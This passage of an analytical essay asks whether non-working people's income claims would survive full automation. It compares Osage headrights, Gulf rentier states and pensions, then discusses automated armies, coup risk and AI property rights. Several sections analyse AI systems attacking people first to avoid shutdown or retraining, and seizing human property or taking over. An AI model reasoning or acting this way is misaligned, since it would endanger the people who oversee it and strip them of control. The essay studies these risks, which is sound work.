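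The headrights outlasted all of this, and Osage Nation's *Minerals Council* announced another quarterly payment in September 2026, 120 years after the law that created them. But about 26% of the headrights belong to people and institutions that are not Osage, according to the Osage Minerals Council (2021), and Congress did not stop outsiders from inheriting them until 1978. In 2011 the federal government paid the tribe $380 million to settle claims that it had mismanaged the tribe's money and minerals (Department of the Interior, *United States and Osage Tribe Announce $380 Million Settlement*, 2011). Russia's vouchers ended up with a few buyers. The ban on selling headrights prevented this, but it did not protect holders from people who managed their income or stood to inherit it.

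### Citizens of the Gulf oil states

Citizens of the Gulf monarchies live partly on their governments' oil income and have few formal ways to defend their share. In Saudi Arabia, all oil income goes to the state, and the state's distribution of it drives most economic growth (Hertog 2026, *Back to the 70s*). Citizens receive much of it as government jobs and cheap energy. *The political economy of reforms under Vision 2030* describes these jobs and subsidies as a kind of welfare system that favours people who already have government posts or who consume the most.

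This income depends much more on citizenship than on being useful. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, a citizen whose job has little purpose is much better off than a foreign construction worker. Foreigners make up roughly nine out of ten residents and do nearly all of the private sector's work, but they have no right to the benefits that citizens receive, and the government can send them home.

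In September 2016, after oil prices had fallen, the Saudi government cut ministers' pay by 20% and reduced other state employees' allowances. These were the first such cuts, and they affected about two-thirds of working Saudis, according to VOA (2017). King Salman restored the allowances in April 2017. The government said its revenue was higher than expected. However, Reuters' *Saudi Arabia restores perks to state employees, boosting markets* (2017) reported that people had also called for protests in four cities that weekend. In Bloomberg's *King Scales Back Austerity Plan That Set Saudis Grumbling* (2017), some observers said the rulers were responding to discontent.

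Both explanations may be true, but the government did more than higher revenue required. In June it decided to repay everything employees had lost since September, according to MEED. The king issued that decree when he made his son Mohammed bin Salman crown prince, a time when the royal family had particular reason to want public support.

The reversal did not protect Saudi incomes for long. Oil prices collapsed again in 2020, and the government raised its sales tax from 5% to 15% and stopped a monthly cost-of-living allowance for state employees. The tax was still 15% five years later. The Baker Institute's *The ‘New’ Saudi Arabia, Where Taxes Triple and Benefits Get Cut* points out that Saudis have few ways to influence such decisions. It also cites a Riyadh bank researcher who expected the government to replace most of its welfare spending with cash stipends. Cash would be fairer than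 cheap petrol, which helps people with large cars most, but a government can let a cash payment fall behind prices without announcing a cut.

A claim based on citizenship also ends if the government revokes the citizenship. Since 2024, Kuwait's government has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had become Kuwaiti by marriage. It did this after the emir suspended parliament, or shortly before. People who had lived as Kuwaitis for decades suddenly depended on officials to decide which benefits they could keep.

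### Rulers who do not need taxpayers

*Rentier state theory* tries to explain why oil-rich governments pay their citizens but share little power with them. The economist Hossein Mahdavy described Iran as a rentier state in 1970, and Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the idea in 1987. A rentier state gets most of its income from *rents*, which here means money from selling a natural resource abroad for far more than it costs to extract. The oil industry needs few workers, and the money goes straight to the government.

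According to the theory, a ruler with oil does not have to bargain with his citizens as English kings had to bargain with Parliament when they needed it to approve taxes. He can leave people untaxed, which gives them less reason to ask how he spends the oil money, and he can use some of it to reward supporters and pay for police. Citizens receive an income but have no control over it. If the theory is right, a government that lived on income from machines could treat non-producers in the same way.

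Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes democracy less likely. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Those that exported more oil relative to the size of their economies were less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income and religion. He found some support for three explanations: low taxes combined with generous spending, stronger security forces, and slower growth in the education and skilled jobs that help people organise.

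Comparing countries can mislead, because Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore compared each country with itself as its oil income rose and fell, using data from as early as 1800. They also checked whether oil producers had become democratic more slowly than neighbours without oil. Their 2011 study found no evidence that oil made countries more authoritarian, and several of their results suggested that it helped democracy.

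Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reanalysed these data in 2014 and allowed the effect of oil to change over time. They agreed that oil may have done no harm before the 1970s, but found that from about 1980 it made dictatorships much less likely to become democracies. An average over two centuries would hide this change. They argue that the effect changed because foreign companies had kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments nationalised their oil industries or demanded better terms.

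The nationalisations give Andersen and Ross an independent reason for where they divided the data, which matters because it is easy to find a pattern by choosing the dividing point. Their result also fits the theory better than Ross's original one, because a ruler should stop depending on taxpayers only once he receives the oil money himself. However, all three studies measure how democratic a country is, not whether its citizens get paid. Qatar's government is undemocratic but generous to its citizens, while the rulers of Equatorial Guinea kept much of the oil money and left most people poor. Both governments had oil money, so that alone can't explain why only one of them shared it widely. One difference is that Qatar had far more oil and gas income to share among far fewer citizens.

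### Retired voters

Retired people in democracies do little paid work, but they vote in large numbers. British pensioners did badly while the state pension rose only with prices. In 2010 the government promised the triple lock, which raises the pension each year by the highest of inflation, average earnings growth and 2.5%. From 2016 to 2020 it froze most benefits for people of working age, while the basic state pension rose by about 11%. Pensioners vote much more reliably than younger people on benefits, though many voters also think pensioners have earned their money.

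British governments have still found ways to spend less on pensions. In 2022 ministers left earnings out of the formula for the annual increase, saying that the pandemic had distorted the figures. Pensions rose by 3.1% instead of about 8%, while inflation reached 9%. The pension age also rose from 65 to 66 between 2018 and 2020. People who had not yet retired lost up to about £9,000 each, or a year's pension, although the change did not reduce the weekly payment.

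Greek pensioners could not protect their pensions by voting after 2010, when investors stopped lending to Greece and the government needed loans from other European countries and the International Monetary Fund. The lenders demanded lower spending, so parliament cut pensions repeatedly, and some of the larger ones fell by 40% or more. In January 2015 Greeks elected a party that had promised to end the cuts, and in July 61% of voters rejected the lenders' terms in a referendum. The banks were closed by then and nobody else would lend, so about a week later the government accepted similar terms.

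Greece's highest administrative court ruled in June 2015 that some of the pension cuts violated the constitution. Pensioners waited until 2020 for compensation, and the roughly €1.4 billion they received covered only 11 months. The Greek government was accountable to its voters and courts but did not have the money, and those who did were accountable to voters in other countries.

Pensioners are also in a stronger position than non-producers would be. Most of them used to work, and their children still do. Nearly every worker hopes to retire one day, so a worker who votes to cut pensions is cutting his own. Owners of machines would have no such reason to protect a basic income, because they would not expect to need it.

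### Losses without open seizure

Officials usually changed the form of a claim, who managed it or who qualified for it. Very few holders lost everything in one openly declared confiscation. The samurai received bonds, Native Americans received titles to land, and the Osage were assigned guardians who were supposed to protect them. Alaska's dividend law is still in force, although legislators no longer follow its formula.

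These methods are hard to fight because each step can look legal or even helpful. Holders also lose their claims at different times. One family sells its bonds after a bad harvest and another loses its farm to the tax office five years later, so they never all have reason to protest at once. The burden of proof then falls on individuals, as it did on Native Americans who had to show they had never agreed to a patent.

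Poor holders also lost their property most easily. The samurai spent their buyouts on food, and Tsomah sold her land to pay debts. A scheme for non-producers could guard against this by paying enough to live on from the start and by exempting the asset itself from taxes and creditors. It should also require each holder's consent to any exchange, and cashing a payment should not count as consent.

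The motives for the cuts differed. The Japanese, Saudi and Greek governments cut payments when they were short of money, so a fast-growing economy might have removed the pressure on them. The guardians in Oklahoma and the settlers who wanted reservation land, by contrast, were after assets because of their value, and growth would have made them want those assets even more.

Powerful allies helped only when they had both the means and a reason to act. Japan's former lords had friends in the cabinet who founded a bank for them, but ordinary samurai gained little from belonging to the same class as the ministers. Federal agents could protect the Osage because the local murderers had no power over the agents. But the federal government had also created the guardianship system and was mismanaging the tribe's money.

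### The limits of historical comparison

Five cases cannot show how often claims survive. Historians write about samurai rebellions and the Osage murders because these events were dramatic. A government that pays every pension on time for eighty years gives them less to write about, so a collection of famous cases will make claims look less secure than they usually are. Slow losses can also go unnoticed, and some of the most important ones here, such as payments that fall behind prices, appear only in statistics.

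All of these groups were still of some use. Former samurai became teachers, policemen and officials, and supplied some of the skill that built modern Japan. Saudi citizens serve in the army and the police, and pensioners look after grandchildren. Each group also had some ability to resist, as the Kagoshima rebels, the Saudi protest organisers and the three Coeur d'Alene men showed. Non-producers under full automation might have less to offer than any of these groups and fewer ways to resist, so the better outcomes in this history may be too hopeful a guide.

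White Oklahomans robbed the Osage partly because of prejudice and conquest, and not only because the oil industry could manage without them. Many thought that Native Americans had no right to be rich, and one of the killers told federal agents that white people there thought little of killing an Indian. If non-producers included their own friends and relatives, people in power would find it harder to treat them this way.

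The cost of a claim could also be far smaller relative to the economy in the future. Samurai stipends took a third of the Japanese government's revenue. A payment that starts at 20% of national income and keeps the same purchasing power would take only 0.02% after ten doublings of the economy, and a government might not think it worth the trouble to cancel. But other people might still try to take a claim that costs the nation little. In 1923 the Osage oil payments came to about 0.03% of American national income, and people living nearby killed for them.

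## Whether votes and courts still protect claims when force is automated

Governments that cut or took away claims in the past needed many people to carry out their orders, and some of those people could refuse. Machines might replace soldiers, police and officials as well as workers. If AI systems still obey the people who own or command them, and a country is still a democracy when full automation arrives, non-producers' claims would depend on whether the people in command of the machines kept obeying voters and judges.

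### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that governments and companies look after people largely because they profit from it. If a state got its money from AI, as a rentier state does from oil, it would gain more from spending on data centres than on people. Drago and Laine call this incentive the *intelligence curse*. The government would have no financial reason to fund schools, even if parents always preferred human teachers. Rulers of oil states at least have a reason to develop industries that need workers, because they have to plan for when oil runs out or loses its buyers. A government funded by AI would not face that problem.

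Norway is a partial counterexample. It was already a democracy with independent courts when it found oil, and it has remained one. A democracy that automates would also start with those institutions, though Norway's government still needs its citizens' work and taxes.

In 2021 the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel made a similar argument about democracy, which Trammell and Patel take up. States have existed for about 5,000 years, and nearly all of them were dictatorships until the last two centuries. Garfinkel draws on Acemoglu and Robinson's theory to suggest that industry gave the rich less reason to fear democracy. Voters could easily divide up a landowner's fields but not a car factory, and the factory's owner also gained from the schools that voters wanted. Industry also brought workers together in cities, where they could threaten a government that ignored them.

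Full automation would reverse much of this. Owners would gain nothing from educated workers, voters without wages might demand far more redistribution, and machines could put down protests. Garfinkel would bet that democracy will decline, though he puts little trust in any theory of why it spread. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) also attributes modern democracy to unusual conditions that may not last, and thinks its decline has already begun.

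India does not fit the industrial explanation well. It gave every adult the vote in 1950, when most Indians worked on farms and fewer than one in five could read, and it has held competitive elections ever since, apart from a suspension in the 1970s. Industry is therefore not essential to democracy. But India's leaders needed farmers, soldiers and taxpayers, so its history is not evidence of how a state would behave if it needed none of them.

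### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence through ordinary decisions in the economy, culture and government, without anyone planning it. All three serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they depend on human work. Companies and governments would replace people one task at a time, because those that refused would fall behind their rivals.

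People usually use one of these systems to correct another, for instance by voting for rules that restrain companies. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies also influence governments, and those that grow rich from AI can spend more on lobbying. Redistribution could also make people more dependent on the state. If a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy things again, but the state gains economic leverage over them because they rely on its payments while it no longer needs their taxes.

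The law could also become harder to use. If AI systems drafted and interpreted most legislation, it might grow too complicated for people to follow. Somebody whose payment had stopped might need one AI system to find out whether that was legal and another to argue the case.

The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, is more worried about the people who control AI. He argues that owners of capital have depended on workers throughout history, and that once they no longer do, they will have no incentive to support a basic income. AI companies might even gain the power that workers had lost, because they could bring a whole country to a halt by withholding their systems, as strikers do to a factory by withholding their labour. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

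*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the assumption, which it finds in *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar work, that AI progress continues without interruption while people slowly lose influence. The assumption is doubtful before full automation, because chip factories and power grids still need staff, and political turmoil could delay the machines meant to replace them. Such turmoil would matter much less once machines could build and repair each other.

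### Soldiers who might refuse

In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The troops broke into the building but did little to stop the legislators. Less than three hours after the declaration, 190 legislators had reached the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, the judges said that citizens' resistance and the passive behaviour of soldiers and police had made the quick vote possible.

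One officer's refusal is often not enough to stop a crackdown. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him, other commanders took the army in, and soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands.

Governments can also choose forces that are less likely to refuse orders. In January 2011 Egypt's army, which relied on conscripts, announced that it would not use force against protesters, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned eleven days later. In Bahrain, where most citizens are Shia, the Sunni monarchy had recruited many of its police and soldiers from abroad. Saudi Arabia sent troops in March, and the government crushed the protests there.

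Robots used against a crowd would have no relatives in it. Kulveit and colleagues add that a government's forces may stage a coup if it badly mistreats the people they come from. AI could reduce that risk too, and help a government detect a protest movement before it grew. The political scientist Carles Boix likewise expects AI to help states monitor and repress people.

A leader who wanted to ignore an election or a court would also need fewer accomplices. If each accomplice had a 2% chance of reporting the plot, the chance that nobody reported it would be about 13% for a plot that needed 100 officers and about 90% for one that needed only five people with access to the machines. The leader could test an AI system beforehand on thousands of simulated orders to arrest parliament, and replace it if it refused. Asking a regiment how it would react to such an order would give away the plan.

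### The case for democracy surviving

Citizens who lost their jobs would keep the vote, and under full automation non-producers could be most of the electorate. Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier while democracy lasts, and they think voters could tax inherited wealth very heavily without encouraging the state to violate people's rights in other ways. Zvi is much more pessimistic about the future overall, but he too would expect massive redistribution if voters kept real control.

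Automation might even make elected governments harder to defy. Today a minister depends on officials who can delay or ignore a decision, and machines that followed the law exactly would give officials less room to do so. People in authority also usually keep their positions because everybody expects everybody else to obey, not because they could win a fight. A factory owner could not hold the factory against its workers, and most kings could not have fought off their subjects.

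An elected government commands its army for the same reason. But this expectation protects democracy largely because a plotter has to persuade many others to abandon it at the same time. Someone who could give orders directly to an automated army would not have to persuade them.

Votes also protect people only if voters can judge what is good for them. Jan Kulveit argues in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026) that people might be to advanced AI as a five-year-old is to her parents. Parents can usually change what a child wants, often just by pointing out consequences she had not thought of. If voters were as easy to influence, whoever directed the AI systems could win every election honestly and still cut everyone's payments.

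Kulveit criticises economists, including Trammell, for assuming that states will keep enforcing property rights. He adds that if an analysis assumes the likelier answer to each of ten crucial questions, and each answer is 60% likely to be right, the whole analysis holds only 0.6% of the time. This is a fair warning about any long chain of reasoning, including his own. *Gradual Disempowerment* rests on six main claims, and at 60% each they would all be true about 5% of the time. In both cases the claims are related, so multiplying the chances exaggerates the doubt.

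### The power to destroy

Trammell and Patel answer Garfinkel by distinguishing two kinds of power. People have power if their labour is needed for production, which would no longer be true under full automation. They may also have power if they can do great damage, and this ability could remain widespread. Trammell and Patel think a society could, with some imagination, give people enough power to demand a say in its laws but not enough to endanger everyone. They compare this to going to the gym, which replaced the physical work that used to keep people fit.

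In a reply that Zvi quotes with approval, Kulveit argues that people's share of the useful capacity for violence will fall to zero along with their share of capital. Threats will then stop working, and people will lose control of the state as well.

A small share of force can still be enough to deter someone, as small countries have sometimes shown against much larger ones. In the simplest account, a threat protects a claim if

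q × D > c,

where D is the damage the weaker party could do, q is the chance that it would try and succeed, and c is the cost of honouring the claim. If D is 100 and c is 1, q only has to exceed 1%. The size of the rest of the economy does not appear in the formula. Kulveit's reply is strongest if it is about q, because a state with far more capable machines could probably watch everybody and prevent almost any attack.

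Threats would be a poor basis for an income even if they worked. If one person could endanger a whole society, the government would have good reason to take that ability away, and most non-producers would want it to. If it took thousands of people acting together, the government could arrest the organisers. There may be no threat in between that is strong enough to matter but safe enough for a government to allow. People who lived by threats would also lose the goodwill of those who might otherwise have supported them.

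A lawful power to stop something, such as the citizens' switches that Trammell and Ho considered, would be less dangerous, as long as owners could not remove it.

### Whether a cheap claim is a safe one

Paying $15,000 a year to everyone alive would cost about $123 trillion, slightly more than the world now produces. If the economy doubled ten times, the same payments would cost about 0.1% of world output. Someone with 1% of the world's income could then pay for them ten times over, without any tax or international agreement. Scott Alexander therefore expects, in a post on Astral Codex Ten, that a little redistribution and some charity could let the poor live like kings.

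Zvi agrees that a very small tax would be enough, but he regards it as charity once the recipients have no leverage. A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten likewise argues that under a basic income, politics and law alone would set people's incomes, and nothing would stop a government from halving them.

Foreign aid gives some idea of how people treat cheap obligations to those who cannot enforce them. The main donor countries gave about 0.5% of their national income in the early 1960s and about 0.33% in 2024, although they had become several times richer. In 1970 the United Nations set a target of 0.7%, which most have never reached. In early 2025 the American government cancelled more than four-fifths of its aid agency's programmes within two months. The programmes had cost well under 1% of national income, and the people who depended on them could not vote in the United States.

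Non-producers might do better than aid recipients, since many would be the donors' fellow citizens and some would be their relatives. Aid has continued for more than 60 years and saved millions of lives, so donors do give to people who have no leverage over them. But donors decide how much to give, and they have not given a larger share of their income as their economies have grown.

Support might not stay cheap either. Farms take up more than a third of the world's land, and people would still need food and somewhere to live. If machines could use the same land, leaving it to people would mean giving up what the machines could produce there. The land people live on could then become worth taking, even if paying for their food and clothes were a trivial expense.

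### Constitutions and courts

A constitution can give people a right to an income and prevent an ordinary majority from repealing it. Germany's constitution protects human dignity and bars amendments that affect that principle. In 2010 the Constitutional Court held that dignity entitles everyone in need to a minimum income, enough to survive and take some part in social life. It found that parliament had calculated unemployment benefits improperly and ordered it to recalculate them. Parliament then raised the monthly payment for a single adult from €359 to €364.

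The ruling gave people a right they could claim in court, but left politicians to decide most of the amount. The minimum it guarantees could also be a tiny share of a much larger economy. A constitution could instead promise a fixed percentage of national income and forbid the government to reduce it. Judges would then have less to interpret, and any shortfall would be obvious.

Courts also depend on the government to carry out their judgments. In 2016 the Polish government refused to publish a Constitutional Tribunal ruling and treated it as having no legal force. Voters removed that government in 2023. Elections can therefore remove a government that defies the courts, but only while those in power accept the result. Under full automation, a ruling against the government would take effect only if the machines that move money and guard buildings followed the court's order over the government's.

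### Holdings in several countries

People could own assets abroad, out of reach of their own government. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, Kuwait's foreign investments paid for its government in exile and supported Kuwaitis who had fled. But a government that still controls its territory can get around this by pressuring the owners. In 1940 and 1941 Britain, which needed dollars for the war, made residents hand over many of their American shares in exchange for pounds.

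Foreign assets can also be seized by the country where they are located. Countries may refrain from seizing each other's assets if each could retaliate. Suppose country A's citizens own assets worth 10 in country B, and B's citizens own assets worth 10 in A. Neither country gains if both seize these assets. But if B's citizens own 50 in A, mutual seizure leaves A with a net gain of 40.

Spreading assets across countries therefore works best when several of similar strength invest heavily in each other. If one country outgrew all the others combined, as Trammell and Patel fear, assets held elsewhere would offer owners little protection from it, and assets inside it would depend on its goodwill.

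### Command over automated forces

An army could require several people to approve an order before its machines would carry it out. Suppose five officials hold keys, any three can authorise force, and each has a 10% chance of approving an illegal order. If they decide independently, the chance that at least three approve it is about 0.9%. If one president appoints all five for their loyalty, the chance could be close to 100%. The keyholders would therefore have to owe their positions to different institutions, such as parliament, the courts and regional governments. Outside experts would also have to check that the machines had no hidden way to accept orders from one person.

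Automation might weaken older divisions of military power. The American constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time, so no president can keep an army without Congress's consent. An automated army would need no wages, and a commander who also controlled the factories and power stations could supply it without new money.

A country with rivals might also give up divided command because it slows decisions. Kulveit and colleagues expect military competition to push states towards giving AI more power, so any restriction would work better if other countries adopted it too. Carvalho recommends competition policy to keep economic and political power from concentrating in a few AI companies. A government would then have other suppliers if one company tried to dictate terms, but the policy would not restrain the government itself.

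Developers could also build AI systems that refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers are supposed to. If the same system ran every machine, one refusal could stop an entire force, whereas Xu's refusal stopped only himself. This would work only if the commander could not retrain the system or replace it with a more obedient one, and if the system could recognise an illegal order even when somebody had forged the evidence.

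An early dispute over such limits concerned what the law allows. According to the Astral Codex Ten podcast, the Pentagon tried in January 2026 to renegotiate a contract that bound it to Anthropic's usage policy, so that it could use the company's AI for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic asked for a guarantee that its AI would not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without a human in the loop, and the Pentagon refused.

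A system that refused only unlawful orders would still enforce a law that cancelled everyone's basic income, as long as the legislature had passed it properly. To protect that income, the system would have to treat some laws as invalid, which would give its developers, or the system itself, a veto over elected politicians. Basing its refusals on constitutional court rulings would avoid giving them that veto, provided that the government did not control the court.

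### Settling claims early

People could use the bargaining power their labour gives them to obtain strong claims before they lose it. Acting early helps more if they secure a transfer than a promise, because the other side can later reconsider a promise. If people already held shares in their own names, or independent institutions already held the keys, a future government would at least have to take them back openly.

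*Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality*, a reply to the AI Futures Project's scenario, warns against a single final settlement. If people expect the arrival of AGI to settle everyone's wealth permanently, each has a reason to grab as much as possible beforehand and to oppose safety measures that might delay the payoff. In the scenario's epilogue, people receive claims to resources in space and can sell those claims, so those who are rich now could end up owning most of them. The reply proposes banning such sales and distributing most of the resources in later rounds, so that people could correct mistakes between rounds.

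Later rounds would be a promise that might not be kept, because the people deciding them might owe nothing to those waiting for a share. In a comment on the reply, one reader argues that the rich would use their wealth to change the law in their favour, so a society could prevent extreme inequality only if it started out fairly equal. On this view, an early settlement that gave everyone an equal share they could not sell would be safer than one based on present wealth. It would also leave people less to gain by grabbing assets beforehand.

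Voters may not demand any of this in time. American employment was still growing in late 2026, and most people lived on wages. They could still strike or withhold their taxes, but few had lost enough to make a share in the machines their main demand.

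## Whether AI systems would respect human property

Dividing command of an automated army among several officials works only if the machines obey them. AI systems might also come to own wealth or control armed force, either because people allowed it or because nobody could prevent it. People who lived on shares or land would then own property in an economy where AI systems were the most powerful participants.

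### Law that the strong need among themselves

The economist Robin Hanson argued in a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*, that people should worry less about sharing values with robots than about sharing law with them. He compared the distant future to a foreign country where somebody plans to retire. A pensioner there has few skills to offer and may find the local customs strange, but she can live well if her neighbours respect her property. Robots would need law to keep the peace among themselves, and Hanson thought people could prosper for a long time under the same law.

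AI systems might still prefer a property law that left people out. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights* (2026), responds that if a coalition of AI systems took everything people owned, each member would fear that the others would turn on it next, and would work and invest less. He asks why the other 49 American states do not seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. They could amend the constitution to allow it, and they would easily win a civil war. He thinks affection for Alaskans is part of the reason, but the main reason is that seizing the wealth would damage everyone's trust in property.

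This argument applies even if people do no useful work and live entirely on rents and dividends, because seizing their property would weaken the rule that protected the AI systems' own. It does require the AI systems to own something, so Assadi would let them earn wages and hold property. He also thinks this would give companies a stronger incentive to build well-behaved AI, because they could recover their training costs only from systems that were willing to pay.

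### A game with and without rights

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, make a similar proposal but rely on the value of trade. They treat people and AI systems as two players with conflicting goals. At present a company may shut down or retrain a system that pursues its own goals. A capable system therefore has a reason to attack first, and people who foresee this have a reason to attack before it does. Here "attack" means trying to disable the other side permanently. In the table, the AI systems' payoff comes first. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

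| Without rights | People attack | People leave AI systems alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI systems leave people alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If people attack, AI systems get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people hold back, AI systems get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. AI systems do better by attacking in both cases, and the same is true for people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each get 3,000 if both held back.

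A right against shutdown would not reliably solve this, because people would lose whatever AI systems gained from it. Suppose a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. AI systems would need more than 1,000 to prefer obedience to fighting. That would leave people with less than 3,000, so people would do better to leave the AI systems alone, and the AI systems could then profit by attacking.

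Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue anyone who harms them, as companies can. An AI system could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and both sides would gain. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and an attack ends all future trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than it could get from a successful surprise attack.

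| With rights | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI systems trade** | 0 / 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

Trading is now the best choice for a player who expects the other side to trade. But a player who expects an attack still does best by attacking, so war remains possible even though both sides would be better off without it. The more the trade is worth, the less trust they need. If it is worth 10,000 to each side, a player should trade unless they think the chance of an attack is above about 83%. If it is worth only 5,100, the limit is about 9%. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, before AI systems are dangerous, to show that people mean to trade.

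They leave impatience out of the model and say that including it would generally only increase the number of trades needed. That is too optimistic, because the present value of future gains has a limit. If players discount the future by 5% a year, a gain of 3 every day is worth about 22,000 now. A gain of 3 every month is worth only about 720, so an attack would be worth more however long the trading went on.

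### What people could still sell

Trade protects people only if they have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails otherwise, but they think people might stay useful for a long time, even to AI systems that do everything better. They imagine a system whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible and which is short of chips. Using chips to steer repair robots would leave fewer for finding primes, so the system might pay people to maintain its servers instead. But if the scarce resource were energy, which people need to survive, unlike chips, the system would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve.

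Kulveit objects that an AI system can simply start another copy of itself, which might cost far less to run than it costs to feed a person. Salib and Goldstein would reply that a shortage of chips would limit the number of copies, but that limit would last only as long as the shortage. After that, people could still sell their land, minerals and machines, but they could sell each of these only once.

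Some evidence suggests that economic ties reduce violence. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had historically traded with each other. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The trial may be more relevant to non-producers, because an investor can gain from peace without needing anyone's labour. It suggests that AI systems might treat people better if the systems held shares in businesses that depended on people, though those shares would be worth little if people had no money to spend.

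Even without trade, AI systems might avoid a fight because fighting destroys resources. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that destroys 20% of all resources and that each side has a 50% chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer a settlement that gave them more. But if AI systems had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1%, they could expect about 98% from fighting. They would then not let people keep more than about 2%, regardless of who legally owned what. In a vastly larger economy, 2% could still be a good living, but it would depend on people's ability to do damage.

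### Titles against a far stronger party

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, thinks it is bizarre to assume that superintelligent systems would care about human property titles. In remarks that Zvi quotes, he compares asserting property rights against them to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs the internet forum LessWrong, adds that property has not been robust to changes this large in the past.

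In February 2026, Kulveit similarly criticised economists for taking the enforcement of property rights for granted. A model that assumes secure property also assumes a good deal about who will govern, and that the players can be counted, although AI systems might copy themselves, split up or merge.

Yudkowsky's comparison with the sea works best for a single system that is stronger than everybody else combined, because many AI systems of similar strength might have to reach agreements with one another. Assadi accepts that his argument fails for a single dominant system, since there would be no other powerful owners to alarm. Salib and Goldstein likewise say "We are dead either way" of systems that could overpower humanity with little loss to themselves.

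Much therefore depends on how likely one system is to pull far ahead. This could happen if AI improved its own software faster and faster without needing more chips. Assadi put the chance at 5% to 10% at the start of 2026. Based on past research, he thought the odds were roughly even that each doubling of effort would more than double software efficiency, which is the condition for this acceleration. He then lowered his estimate because past progress had also relied on more chips and fresh data. He calls the evidence very noisy, so his estimate is a weak basis for decisions about a whole society's income.

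Soviet history supports Habryka on existing titles and Assadi on property as an institution. Between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, took crops from peasants and banned private trade. Production collapsed, and Lenin soon allowed private trade again, but he did not return the big factories to their former owners. AI systems could likewise find that they need a system of property and still not return assets to their human owners.

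Kulveit's problem of counting the players may have a legal solution. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose companies that people would own and AI systems would run. Only an AI system with access to the company's secure digital certificate could sign its contracts or spend its money. If the company broke the law, a court could make it pay damages, however many copies of an AI system were involved. The AI managers would need the company's money and computing power for their own goals, so they would have a reason to obey the law even if they didn't care about it. The proposal would not help if the managers were strong enough to ignore the court.

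### Rules for AI systems only

Zvi expects AI systems to be able to take human property while respecting each other's. He says this has often happened to groups that had much of the wealth but little power.

Salib and Goldstein mention such a case, the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated its victims' property and targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent. Other traders could not recover their loans to imprisoned merchants, so foreigners became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese. Assadi predicts this kind of damage. But the Inquisition continued for more than two centuries because the people who took the property did not bear most of the losses.

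Assadi himself discusses the Cherokee, whom the American government forced off their land in the 1830s despite its treaties with them. He blames racism and the government's failure to keep settlers out, and argues that the removal harmed American interests, because other tribes stopped trusting American offers and later wars became harder to avoid. But it did not make white Americans doubt that their own property was safe. Georgia gave Cherokee land to white citizens by lottery, and the winners could rely on their new titles. Everybody could see whose property was protected and whose was not. Alaskans are less clearly separate from other Americans, which is one reason why seizing their wealth would alarm people in Ohio.

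"AI systems only" would be an equally clear line if AI formed a separate society. Assadi thinks such a separation is less likely if many kinds of AI develop gradually inside organisations that also include people. He adds that denying AI systems any rights would itself divide the world into humans and AI, and that slave revolts have often led to massacres of free people. He also argues that large differences in ability need not lead to theft, since Amazon does not rob a man who sells ice cream on the beach. But both are subject to a state stronger than either of them, so the example does not show what would happen if Amazon were stronger than the state.

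A better reply to Zvi is that AI systems may become obsolete too. A system that expected newer models to overtake it would have a reason to protect owners who could no longer compete, just as workers have a reason to protect pensions. Excluding humans because they had fallen behind would set a precedent that its own successors could use against it. This reason would disappear if the system could upgrade itself, or pass its goals and property on to the newer model.

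### Lawful ways to lose property

AI systems could take what people own without breaking the law. A general law that human owners could not afford to comply with would have much the same effect as confiscation, and it would not threaten other AI systems, because it would leave their own titles intact.

Suppose a plot of land could earn $1 million a year with a data centre on it, and a tax takes 90% of what land could earn. An AI company pays $900,000 and keeps $100,000. A family living on an identical plot owes the same amount and has to sell. If buyers want a 5% return, the plot is worth $20 million without the tax but only $2 million with it. The family could rent a similar plot for two years with that money. They would be fine if the government shared the tax revenue equally among people, but if AI systems controlled the budget, they might spend the revenue on more machines. A tax on matter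 or sunlight could work the same way and would leave people with even fewer places to go.

Salib and Goldstein observe that governments rarely ruin foreign companies with taxes, even though those companies can't vote. Governments want the business that the companies bring. People who produce nothing would be like foreign companies that bring no business.

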